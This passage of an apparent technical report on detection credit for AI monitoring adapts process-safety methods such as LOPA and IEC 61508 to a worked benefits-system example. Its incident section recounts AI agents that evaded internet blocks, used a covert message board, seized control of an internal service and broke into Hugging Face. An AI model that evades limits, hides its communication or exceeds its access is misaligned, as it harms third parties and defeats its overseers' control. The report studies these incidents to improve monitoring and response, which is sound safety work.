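An assessor who wanted to use these results would need two further pieces of evidence. The first is the distribution of response times, because Xiao and colleagues give only one time for each type of agent, which isn't enough to calculate how often a response would be late. The second is evidence that an agent can recognise and repair an incident it caused, since the same weakness in its reasoning could cause the incident and prevent the response. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker.

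### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI allows much more time to respond to dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation. Press accounts of its plan, announced in August 2026, differ. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a single 30-minute limit, after which the process "is immediately halted", which suggests an automatic stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports two 30-minute periods, one for alerting staff and one for staff to rule out a false alarm.

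OpenAI's announcement, described earlier, supports the second account. The company aims to issue an alert within half an hour and, for the highest-priority alerts, gives the paged teams another half hour to rule out a false positive. It expects people to carry out the pause and does not mention an automatic halt at the end of either period.

If both steps took their full half-hour, an hour would pass between the first concern and the decision to pause. In that time, agents as fast as those in the AIR experiments could complete about 50 to 350 tasks. The hour is a target, not a measured result, and the announcement sets no deadline for pausing after lower-priority alerts.

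The benefits operator could automate OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt. If nobody had contained the fault or dismissed the alert within 2 hours, the system would hold all refusals. The monitor could then start a response by itself, so its alert would count as detection even if nobody read it. Under the lognormal assumption, and if dismissing a false alarm takes as long as containing a real fault, staff would settle about 81% of alerts before the hold began. Four false alarms a year would therefore cause fewer than one unnecessary hold. If the hold worked, a fault detected 2 hours after it began would last at most 4 hours. Some drills should test the hold by leaving the alert unanswered.

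## When detection may be credited, and how much

Seeded-fault tests and drills measure coverage, delay and response time. The assessor must then decide whether the results justify giving the benefits operator any credit for detection, and how much. Process plants have used rules for this for decades. Most of those rules carry over to AI systems, but the requirement that a safeguard be independent is much harder to meet.

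### Five tests

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a conference paper on process safety, give credit only to safeguards that are independent of the initial failure and of each other, capable of acting fast enough, well maintained and proven to work. The operator must also document all of this and audit it periodically. GE's manual for its risk-analysis software has a similar list, which GE attributes to IEC 61511. For detection, the requirements amount to five tests:

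| Test | How the benefits operator might fail it | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects this kind of failure | It raises no alarm when an update affects one small group | Give no credit for that kind of fault, but consider credit for others |
| Exposure time is shorter than time to harm | Staff contain faults after 8 hours instead of 3 | Give no credit for preventing missed payments, only for reducing their number |
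| The response works | Nobody on the night shift may stop the system | Credit only the hours when someone can stop it, or ask for an automatic hold |
| The safeguard is independent of what failed | The faulty update also corrupts the data that the monitor reads | Reduce the credit to allow for shared failures, or ask for a redesign |
| Someone else can audit the evidence | The operator kept no records of its drills | Give no credit until there are records |

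In the second row, a fault that lasts 8 hours produces 48 extra refusals, 18 more than staff can correct before payments fall due. If the assessment limits how often people miss payments, this response gets no credit. But 48 is far fewer than the 2,160 refusals expected with the audit alone, so the response would get a lot of credit in a calculation of expected harm. The assessor therefore has to know whether the credit will lower the estimate of how often people miss payments or the estimate of expected harm.

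Some failures need a redesign because more evidence could not help. One example is a monitor that reads letters only after the system has sent them.

A good result on one test cannot make up for a bad result on another. Srivastava shows this for the first three with a simple product:

Share of failures stopped = d × t × c

Here d is the share of failures detected, t is the share of those in which someone intervenes in time, and c is the share of timely interventions that contain the failure. Suppose the benefits monitor detects 90% of faults, 8.5% of responses are late, and 5% of the timely responses are wrong, as in the earlier examples. The product is 0.9 × 0.915 × 0.95, or 78%, so 22% of faults still lead to missed payments, compared with the 10% an assessor would expect from coverage alone.

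The three shares can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because each is measured only on the failures that passed the previous step. But using the product to estimate the reduction in harm requires other assumptions, including that the failures the monitor catches are as dangerous as those it misses. If it mostly catches harmless ones, the real reduction in harm will be smaller than the product.

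### Layer of protection analysis

In layer of protection analysis, or *LOPA*, the analyst estimates how often a cause occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each independent safeguard's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. The result is a rough estimate of how often the consequence will still occur, usually to the nearest power of ten.

In the benefits example, faulty updates occur twice a year. If the monitor and staff together failed one time in ten, people would miss payments because of a faulty update 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. If the operator would tolerate this only once in 20 years, another safeguard would have to cut the rate to a quarter. A test that rejected half of the faulty updates before release would not be enough, even if it were fully independent of the monitor.

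Analysts usually assign an operator's response to an alarm a probability of failure of at least 0.1, so the response reduces the estimated risk by at most a factor of ten. This reduction is called one LOPA credit. Bridges and Clark report that some companies give a human response no credit at all, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that checks whether a response qualifies for one credit and whether it might qualify for more. The tool cannot justify a second credit, but the tenfold limit is a convention that an analyst can exceed with a more detailed study.

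There are good reasons for the convention. Bridges and Clark estimate that people fail to respond properly to about 5% of alarms even when training, procedures, workload and other conditions are as good as possible. Analysts normally round this up to 10%. Conditions are often worse, and fatigue alone can raise error rates by up to 20 times. If staff do not practise a response often enough, Bridges and Clark assume it will fail every time. Where a site relies on drills as its evidence, they expect everyone who may have to respond to take part in one about once a year.

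The equipment can fail too. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives example calculations in which the hardware's failure probability is 4.5% if the alarm runs on the plant's ordinary control system, or 2.4% if it runs on safety-rated equipment. Combining the 4.5% with a 5% chance of human failure gives about 9.3%, which is nearly all of the 10%. Even if the person never made a mistake, the ordinary equipment would limit the reduction in risk to a factor of about 22.

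Many responses should receive less credit than the cap allows. If 22% of the benefits faults get through, the monitor and staff reduce the frequency of missed payments by a factor of less than five. An assessor who entered 0.1, the usual figure for alarms, would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

### Automatic diagnostics under IEC 61508

In IEC 61508, *diagnostics* are automatic tests that a safety device runs to find its own faults. The equivalent in the benefits example is a check that the monitor still receives data. Without such a check, the monitor in the earlier example, which staff tested once a year, would not be working 21% of the time.

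The strictest conditions apply to a device that has to act more than once a year, which the standard calls *high demand*. There are two ways to credit its diagnostics. The first is the comparison with process safety time described earlier, which requires the device to be able to find its own fault and make the process safe before harm is done.

The alternative compares how often the tests run with how often the device has to act. According to exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions*, a paper from a company that certifies safety equipment, part 2 of the 2010 edition allows full credit if the tests run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. The device must also shut the process down automatically when it finds a dangerous fault in itself. Tests that run less often get no credit on this basis. The conditions differ between types of device, including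 those with a backup, so an assessor should cite the standard itself, not a summary, for the relevant clause.

If there are two faulty updates a year, checking at 100 times the demand rate means 200 checks a year, or one every 44 hours. A daily check of the data feed would qualify for full credit, but a weekly check, at 26 times the demand rate, would get none.

exida considers the limit of 100 excessive, and a simple model supports its view. Suppose the monitor breaks at a random moment between two checks, and faulty updates also arrive at random. If x is the average number of faulty updates between checks, the chance that a check finds the problem before the next faulty update arrives is (1 − e^(−x)) ÷ x:

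| Checks per faulty update | Chance of finding the broken monitor in time | Credit under the 100-times rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | None |
| 2 | 79% | None |
| 10 | 95% | None |
| 26 | 98% | None |
| 100 | 99.5% | Full |

exida reports that a device could get 78% of the credit with tests at only twice the demand rate, which is close to the figure in the table. As a certifier, exida says it must still enforce the limit until it can justify a different one in a peer-reviewed paper.

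But the model assumes that the monitor and the AI system fail at unrelated times. If one update both breaks the data feed and starts the wrongful refusals, even frequent checks can't find the broken monitor beforehand. The operator would then have 5 hours to find the broken feed and hold refusals before harm is done. The comparison with process safety time is therefore the safer condition to use for AI systems.

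A further condition, which exida cites as clause 7.4.4.1.5 of part 2, allows credit only if the test interval plus the repair time is less than the *mean time to restore* used in the calculation. exida argues that any device meets this condition automatically, because the time to restore includes the time to detect the fault. The condition can still expose an inconsistent calculation, such as one that assumes a broken monitor is always working again within 8 hours when the operator checks the data feed once a week.

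The diagnostics can also fail. According to Analog Devices, the machinery standard IEC 62061 requires diagnostics either to be as reliable as the safety function they check or to be tested every two years. The benefits operator should therefore disconnect the data feed from time to time to see whether the check detects the loss.

### Two monitors

An operator whose monitor misses too many incidents may add a second one. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of incidents and the second misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of incidents (0.1 × 0.2) will get past both. Independence means that the second monitor is no more likely to miss an incident the first one missed than an incident the first one caught.

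Without evidence of independence, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Of every 100 incidents, the first monitor misses 10. The second might catch all 10 of those, or it might catch none of them, because they could all be among the 20 that it misses. For failure probabilities p and q, Srivastava gives the general rule, which is due to the mathematician Fréchet:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability that both fail ≤ min(p, q)

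In the benefits example, the second monitor's value depends almost entirely on this overlap. With the same 3-hour exposure time for every detected fault, the expected harm is:

| Overlap between the monitors | Share of faults both miss | Expected extra refusals per fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18 |
| As expected if misses are independent | 2% | 61 |
| Both miss the same 5% of faults, and are otherwise independent | 5.8% | 142 |
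| The second misses everything that the first misses | 10% | 232 |

An assessor who knows nothing about the overlap should use 10%, which gives the second monitor no credit. The third row is probably more realistic than the second, since a fault that is hard for one monitor to detect is often hard for another. For example, both monitors could miss the same 5% of updates because those updates affect one small group and neither monitor looks at groups separately. A third monitor with the same weakness would not reduce the share missed below 5%.

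The operator can measure the overlap by showing both monitors the same seeded faults and counting those that both miss. Srivastava also asks for a test with both controls degraded, and treats their failures as possibly correlated unless such a test shows otherwise. Two monitors might look independent under normal load but both fall behind when the system is overloaded.

People's mistakes can overlap too. If someone in a work group makes the mistake that starts an incident, Bridges and Clark do not count anyone else in that group, including the supervisor, as an independent safeguard. They also exclude groups that seem unrelated, such as maintenance and operations, because their staff usually come to trust each other too much to be independent. They normally allow an exception if distance or enough time separates the second response from the first, or if the alarm keeps repeating while there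 is still time to act. By this rule, the team that released a faulty benefits update should not be the only one to decide whether an alert about it is genuine.

### When one cause disables both

Two monitors can share a weakness, and so can a monitor and the AI system it watches. Srivastava warns that controls which share code, data, vendors or credentials fail together. The benefits operator could have this problem in several places:

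| What the monitor shares with the system | How one cause could disable both | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | The model misreads a form, then approves its own mistake when it reviews the decision | Use old claims with known outcomes |
| Data | An update deletes claimants' rent from the records that both use | Let the monitor read the original claim forms |
| Credentials | An intruder who takes over the system's account also switches off the monitor | Give the monitor an account that the system cannot use or change |
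| Infrastructure | A server fault delays both the correction of decisions and the alerts | Run the monitor and send its alerts from separate servers |

Even occasional common-cause failures can greatly reduce the credit. Suppose one faulty update in ten also cuts off the monitor's data, and the monitor detects 90% of the others. Coverage falls to 81%, and expected harm rises from 232 extra refusals per fault to 425. The operator could solve much of this problem by treating missing data as an alarm and holding all refusals until the data returns, because an update that cut off the data would then trigger the alarm.

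One cause can also affect several sites. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out the potential for common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. If five benefits offices installed the same faulty update on the same night, an on-call team that could handle one fault within an hour might need much longer for five. The assessor should credit the team at all five offices only after its drills have included this case.

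### Simple limits and complex monitors

For many uses of AI, the three nuclear regulators suggest adding the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. For instance, conventional software could limit what the AI system can output. If every output within the limits is safe, the assessor can rely on the limits rather than on the AI. The regulators also want several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one.

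The benefits operator could add a rule that holds all further refusals once the system has issued 100 within an hour. The system normally refuses about 60 claims an hour, so the rule would almost never cause a false alarm. If an update made the system refuse every claim, it would reach the limit in 20 minutes, after about 80 extra refusals. Without the rule, there would be 240 extra refusals every hour. But the fault in the main example raises refusals only from 60 to 66 an hour, so the rule would almost certainly not trigger. The operator could claim credit for limiting extreme failures, but would still need a more sensitive monitor for subtle ones.

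Adelard's study for the UK nuclear regulator explains why sensitive monitors are hard to make independent. If conventional software could work out the right answer in every case, the operator would use it instead of the AI. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, each with a weakness. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs are the kind the AI can handle, but it usually needs the AI's training data to recognise unfamiliar ones. A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the AI, but it usually depends on the AI's own outputs. A behaviour monitor compares the outputs with limits known to be safe, but a wrong answer can look plausible.

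Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and notes that tighter limits on outputs reduce the benefits of using AI. Independent checks are more practical when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If an AI system designs a part, for example, conventional software may be able to model whether the part is strong enough. The AI can then produce many bad designs without causing harm, as long as the check reliably rejects them.

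The regulators and Adelard both favour limits that do not depend on the AI, but neither offers a formula for how much credit a monitor should get. The regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and Adelard calls for more research into safety monitoring for autonomous AI. An assessor can use their arguments to decide what kind of safeguard to ask for, but needs test results to decide how much credit to give it.

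### Evidence levels for controls

Srivastava's R-BED proposal of November 2026 is more specific about those results. It credits a control only if there is evidence that the control works, and requires limits on an AI system's authority to operate outside the model. It places each control on a ladder:

| Level | What the operator has shown |
|---|---|
| L0, Present | The control exists and is on record |
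| L1, Designed | A review found that the control works outside the model's judgement, that the model cannot bypass it and that it fails safely |
| L2, Observed | Tests measured how well it works, and even a cautious reading of the results meets a threshold set in advance |
| L3, Verified | An independent party verified the test evidence |

The operator has to reach the levels in order. Without a design review, the benefits monitor would stay at L0 even if it did well in tests.

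R-BED rates the independence of the people who produced the evidence on a separate scale. I0 is the team that builds or runs the system, I1 is another team under the same management, I2 is a function within the organisation with its own reporting line, and I3 is an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. For severe or irreversible harms, a control must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3. The evidence for such harms cannot come only from the system's own team.

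The credit a monitor gets depends heavily on the threshold the operator sets. Suppose the benefits monitor passed a design review with a threshold of 90% coverage, but the tests supported only 85%. The monitor would stay at L1 and get no credit against a severe harm, despite catching most faults. The operator would do better to claim less at the start, perhaps 80%, and pass. Lowering the threshold after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

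Nobody has yet shown that these rules improve decisions, and Srivastava describes the ladder as only a proposal. One untested hypothesis is that independent testers find failures that a team misses when testing its own system. Another is that the rules block unsupported decisions without also blocking many good ones. Srivastava also warns that a system can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe if the tests were poor. The ladder is useful for finding gaps in an operator's evidence, but reaching L3 does not by itself justify any particular reduction in risk.

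### Whether strict caps discourage better monitoring

An operator might object that strict rules give it little reason to improve its monitoring. Under the usual LOPA cap, an alarm response that fails 9% of the time gets the same credit as one that fails 2% of the time. The 100-times rule gives no credit for increasing checks from 2 to 50 times the demand rate. If better monitoring does not lower the estimated risk, a manager may prefer to spend the money on something that does.

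However, a cap limits only what the operator can claim. Raising the benefits monitor's coverage from 90% to 95% would prevent 107 wrongful refusals per fault whether or not the assessor credits the improvement. Generous credit can do damage if the operator uses it to justify cutting other safeguards, such as the monthly audit.

Operators can also earn more credit by changing the safeguard. If the benefits system automatically holds refusals when the monitor raises an alarm, the cap on human responses no longer applies to that step. Operators then need separate evidence that the hold works.

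The objection is stronger against all-or-nothing rules. When an operator has good measurements, partial credit like exida proposes would reward each improvement and reflect the risk more accurately. For an AI system, though, the assessor should include faults that could disable both the monitor and the system when calculating that credit, unless tests show that the two fail independently.

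## Detection delays in recorded AI incidents

The benefits operator assumes that its monitor detects a faulty update within 2 hours. An assessor can compare that figure with detection times in real incidents. In the best documented incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call staff and a security team, but it took between 9 and 73 days to recognise what its agents had done, depending on which event counts as the onset.

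### The attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first relevant activity to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed internet access to finish its task. OpenAI had blocked that access, and the agent tried and failed to get around the block. By 13 May, agents were using an internal software service as a message board. On 26 May, some of them reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of this access and saw an agent using the message board.

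On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, so it continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service and it failed. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although a team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. Evaluations restarted on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

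Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, ended it on 13 July and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its own systems, and staff began stopping the evaluations. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI only then recognised that its own agents were probably the attackers. It took the first containment measures that day, but did not shut down the last known version of the models involved until 29 July.

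People at OpenAI therefore had one signal more than six weeks before the break-in and a second two weeks before it. On 27 June the monitor worked and staff investigated what it found, so a more sensitive monitor would not have changed their decision. Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out were in evaluations that began after the restart. To prevent it, staff would also have had to work out why the agents kept evading their limits, and keep the evaluations off until they had fixed the problem.

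OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would leave ample time to pause the agents if staff met OpenAI's target of deciding within 30 minutes. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. The claim also covers only the alert, and in June an alert had not been enough.

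OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, so an overall coverage figure could have looked good even though the company monitored none of these evaluations.

### Disagreements over the dates

Accounts differ slightly on when the incident began. Fortune (2026) traces its origins to 7 May, citing a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from the same talk, a training run began on 7 May and the first agent misbehaved on 8 May. OpenAI's own blog timeline starts on 12 May, with the first message between agents.

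Fortune dates the break-in to 9 July and OpenAI dates it to 11 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline may explain the difference. The attackers' actions that Hugging Face recovered run from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days, but Hugging Face says the agents spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. The earlier actions were probably preparation elsewhere.

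It is harder to establish when Hugging Face detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, places detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests detection on Saturday 11 July. The detection delay could therefore be between a few hours and two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which may mean that a signal went unaddressed over the weekend.

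The sources also disagree about when OpenAI knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which two people said OpenAI realised its role after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. Others told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July, three days later than in OpenAI's account. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. A difference of up to four days is large relative to the total delay of nine days from the break-in.

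METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, also studied the incident. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their work leaves out the warnings in May and June and the recognition on 20 July. For those, an assessor has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings.

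### How the choice of events changes the delay

Even with OpenAI's dates, the measured delay varies enormously:

| Event counted as onset | Days until staff traced the alert (27 June) | Days until staff found the service compromised (5 July) | Days until OpenAI recognised its role (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt to get around a limit (8 May) | 50 | 58 | 73 |
| First forbidden internet access (26 May) | 32 | 40 | 55 |
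| Agents take control of the internal service (26 June) | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) | – | – | 12 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | – | – | 9 |

An operator that wanted to look good could report a delay of 1 day and a critic could report 73 days, both using real dates.

The onset depends on which harm the credit is for. For the harm to Hugging Face, the onset is 11 July, and earlier events were precursors. OpenAI recognised its role a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack, so its detection prevented none of that harm. For agents escaping OpenAI's control, the onset is 8 May, even though that day's attempt failed, because an episode that could cause harm is still an incident.

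The choice of detection date matters less than it seems to, because it does not change the exposure time. On 27 June staff understood what the agents were doing but not how serious it was, and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that was detection. Counting it as detection reduces the detection delay from 73 days to 50 but adds the other 23 days to the response time. Either way, the exposure time is 73 days if the first measures on 20 July count as full containment, and 82 days if it runs to the last shutdown on 29 July. An assessor should therefore ask for the exposure time of each past incident and be wary of an operator that offers only the detection delay.

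Operators can also shorten an incident's recorded duration by splitting it in two. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and agents got around its limits again by 8 July. This could be recorded as two incidents, one lasting 9 days (26 June to 5 July) and the other 12 days (8 to 20 July). But the first episode was never fully contained, because staff had closed one route without dealing with the behaviour that led agents to look for another. The benefits operator would make the same mistake if it restored last week's version, reinstalled the faulty update two days later and logged two short incidents.

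### Other recorded cases

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations dated back to April. An incident in April would have happened 91 to 120 days before the disclosure. The detection delay would have been shorter than that, since Anthropic must have known about the incidents before it announced them.

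Another case involves OpenAI and access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026 and OpenAI became aware of it in August, so the detection delay was between 44 and 74 days. The Australian government, which was in a better position to protect the portal's users, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it took place. If containment depends on somebody outside the company, the response time includes the time it takes to tell them.

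Detection delays in road vehicles last seconds. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software did not recognise the danger of a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to wait another second before acting because the company was worried about false alarms. The safety driver was looking away from the road.

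| Case | Onset | First signal | Detection | Containment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents evading limits at OpenAI | 8 May 2026 | Late May | 27 June or 20 July | 20 to 29 July | An internal team, monitoring tools and responders |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 11 to 13 July | 11 to 13 July | 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring and staff |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unclear | August | Unclear | OpenAI |
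| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uber test car | At the latest 5.6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact | None before impact | The car's software |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in within two and a half days, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part in it. Hugging Face used AI to sort its security alerts and pick out related ones. An AI company seeking credit for detecting such an attack could not assume that every victim would be so well equipped. It could reasonably claim some credit for a tested channel through which victims can reach its on-call staff.

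Hugging Face also found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack commands. Few response plans would cover this problem. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have one ready. An operator whose response depends on an AI tool should test that tool on realistic incident data in a drill.

These few cases are enough to refute an argument that a capable company would surely notice a serious incident within hours, but not to estimate how long detection usually takes. Incidents that staff catch in ten minutes seldom make the news, so publicised delays may be longer than usual. But the cases also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, whose delays are still growing. An assessor cannot tell from the cases alone which effect is larger, and needs other methods to correct for unseen incidents.

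The cases from 2026 are also alike in that they come from AI developers and most involve models breaking into other people's systems during tests. Counting wrongful refusals is a very different task, so replacing the benefits operator's 2-hour figure with nine days would make no sense. Recreating the mistakes in drills would be more useful. Testers could seed a fault during a week of planned changes, when staff have an innocent explanation for any alert. They could also restart the faulty version after staff think they have fixed it, and time how long anyone takes to notice.

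### Reporting deadlines

An operator's record of meeting legal reporting deadlines does not show that it detects incidents quickly, because the deadlines start only when the operator learns of an incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The shorter limits for deaths and the most widespread incidents also start at awareness. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

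So neither deadline is counted from onset. Suppose the benefits operator had to meet a 15-day deadline of this kind, and the monthly audit found a faulty update 360 hours (15 days) after onset. The operator could wait another 14 days, report the fault 29 days after it began, and still be on time. With the new monitor, it might report the same fault within a day of onset, but its record of meeting the deadline would be perfect in both cases.

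It can also be unclear when awareness begins. In the OpenAI case, 23 days passed between the alert that staff traced on 27 June and the recognition on 20 July, longer than either law's 15-day limit. If an operator's legal team and its safety team use different dates, the assessor should ask for both. The report date still sets the latest possible date for detection.

Many incidents would never trigger a reporting deadline. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that most of the triggers in both laws require harm to have already occurred. An exception in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. An incident that staff contain before anyone is harmed may therefore never appear in official reports. Incidents that do cause harm may also go unreported if the harm is below a high threshold. Gomez and colleagues give the example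 of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but falls short of SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Harm with no clear onset

Some harm builds up without any single event that would qualify as an incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that rules built around single events systematically miss this harm. They designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real and constructed incidents. The criteria worked well when an incident was severe and had a definite start, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

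Harm that accumulated was much harder to classify. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate, even though the combined harm was severe. Gomez and colleagues therefore grouped incidents that share a root cause and rated the group, as EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to do with computer failures.

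Grouping solved only part of the problem. The criteria required a severity of 4, and Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images did not reach 4 in any one category of harm on their written scale. They escalated the case anyway because of its overall severity. That seems right, but an assessor who followed the scale strictly could have rejected it.

Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing conditions* for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, such as psychological harm from talking to chatbots. These harms have no onset, so they have no detection delay. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing an approach from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The operator would monitor the rate of harm, its severity and who suffers it, and respond to an abnormal change.

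Even in normal operation, the benefits system wrongly refuses 1% of claims, or 3 an hour. Over 30 days it makes 2,160 wrongful refusals, as many as an average faulty update causes before the monthly audit finds it. But in this case there is no faulty update to detect, and each refusal looks like an isolated mistake.

Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals rose steadily from 1% to 1.5% over six months, and the operator's tolerance was 1.2%. The rate would pass 1.2% after about 73 days, by which time the system would have wrongly refused about 525 extra claims. If the monitor raised an alarm the next day, the operator could report a delay of one day from the breach of tolerance. The assessor should also count the harm done before the breach, because the operator chose to tolerate it by setting the tolerance there. If the rate stayed at 1%, the alarm would never sound, however many people the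 system wrongly refused.

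## Setting the credit when failure data are thin

Even ten years of operation would give the benefits operator only about 20 real faults to learn from, many of them in versions of the system that no longer exist. The assessor can still set a credit by working out how badly the monitor and the staff could perform and still be consistent with the few observations available.

### Three unknowns

Expected yearly harm depends on how often faults occur, what share of them the monitor detects, and how long detection and response take. Good evidence about one of these is not enough to estimate the others.

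One recorded fault a year could mean that one fault occurs and the monitor detects it, or that ten occur and the monitor misses nine. Short detection delays do not prove that coverage is high, because the operator can time only the faults it finds. A seeded-fault test can measure coverage, but not how often faults occur, because the testers decide how many to introduce.

Each unknown needs its own range. If an operator estimates two faults a year from four faults in two years, the true rate could be as high as 4.6 a year at 95% confidence, assuming faults arrive at random. Even an operator that recorded no faults in two years could not rule out a rate of 1.5 a year at the same confidence level.

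### Can anyone quantify an AI component's failures?

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give several reasons for their 2024 statement that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The checks engineers use on conventional software may not quantify all the errors in an AI system. Many AI systems change in use, which can quickly make earlier test results obsolete. Most are also too complex for testing alone to give much assurance.

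Taken literally, the statement is too strong. The operator can estimate a failure probability by checking a random sample of decisions, and might find that the benefits system wrongly refuses 1% of claims. But the statement is much harder to dispute for other failures, because the sample cannot show how likely the next update is to be faulty or how the system will treat a kind of claim it has never received.

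Later work offers ranges and upper limits for risk, but not the missing method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail. It describes an adaptation for AI that produces a range of risk, with the assumptions and uncertainty written down, rather than the single probability a nuclear engineer might calculate from past failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites preliminary work that applies conservative statistics to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Such methods can put an upper limit on the probability of failure, but only if their assumptions hold.

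A monitor is easier to quantify than the system it watches, because testers can seed as many faults as they have time for.

### What a clean run of tests supports

If a monitor misses a share p of faults, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of detecting all of n independent seeded faults. At 95% confidence, an assessor rejects any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is:

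p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 bound it below 1%, and 2,995 bound it below 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

Suppose the benefits operator seeds 20 faults. The monitor detects all of them, in 2 hours on average, and staff contain each one in another hour. A detected fault then causes an average of 18 extra refusals, compared with 2,160 for a missed one. The monitor could still be missing up to 13.9% of faults, so the tests support coverage of only 86%. At that coverage, the expected harm per fault is 0.861 × 18 + 0.139 × 2,160, or 316 extra refusals, which is a 6.8-fold reduction. If the operator claimed 100% coverage, the reduction would be 120-fold.

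| Seeded faults, all detected | Coverage supported at 95% confidence | Expected extra refusals per fault | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 572 | 3.8-fold |
| 20 | 86% | 316 | 6.8-fold |
| 29 | 90% | 228 | 9.5-fold |
| 59 | 95% | 124 | 17-fold |
| 299 | 99% | 39 | 55-fold |

(The earlier figure of 69% for ten out of ten is the lower end of a two-sided interval. These are one-sided bounds, because only overestimating coverage is dangerous.)

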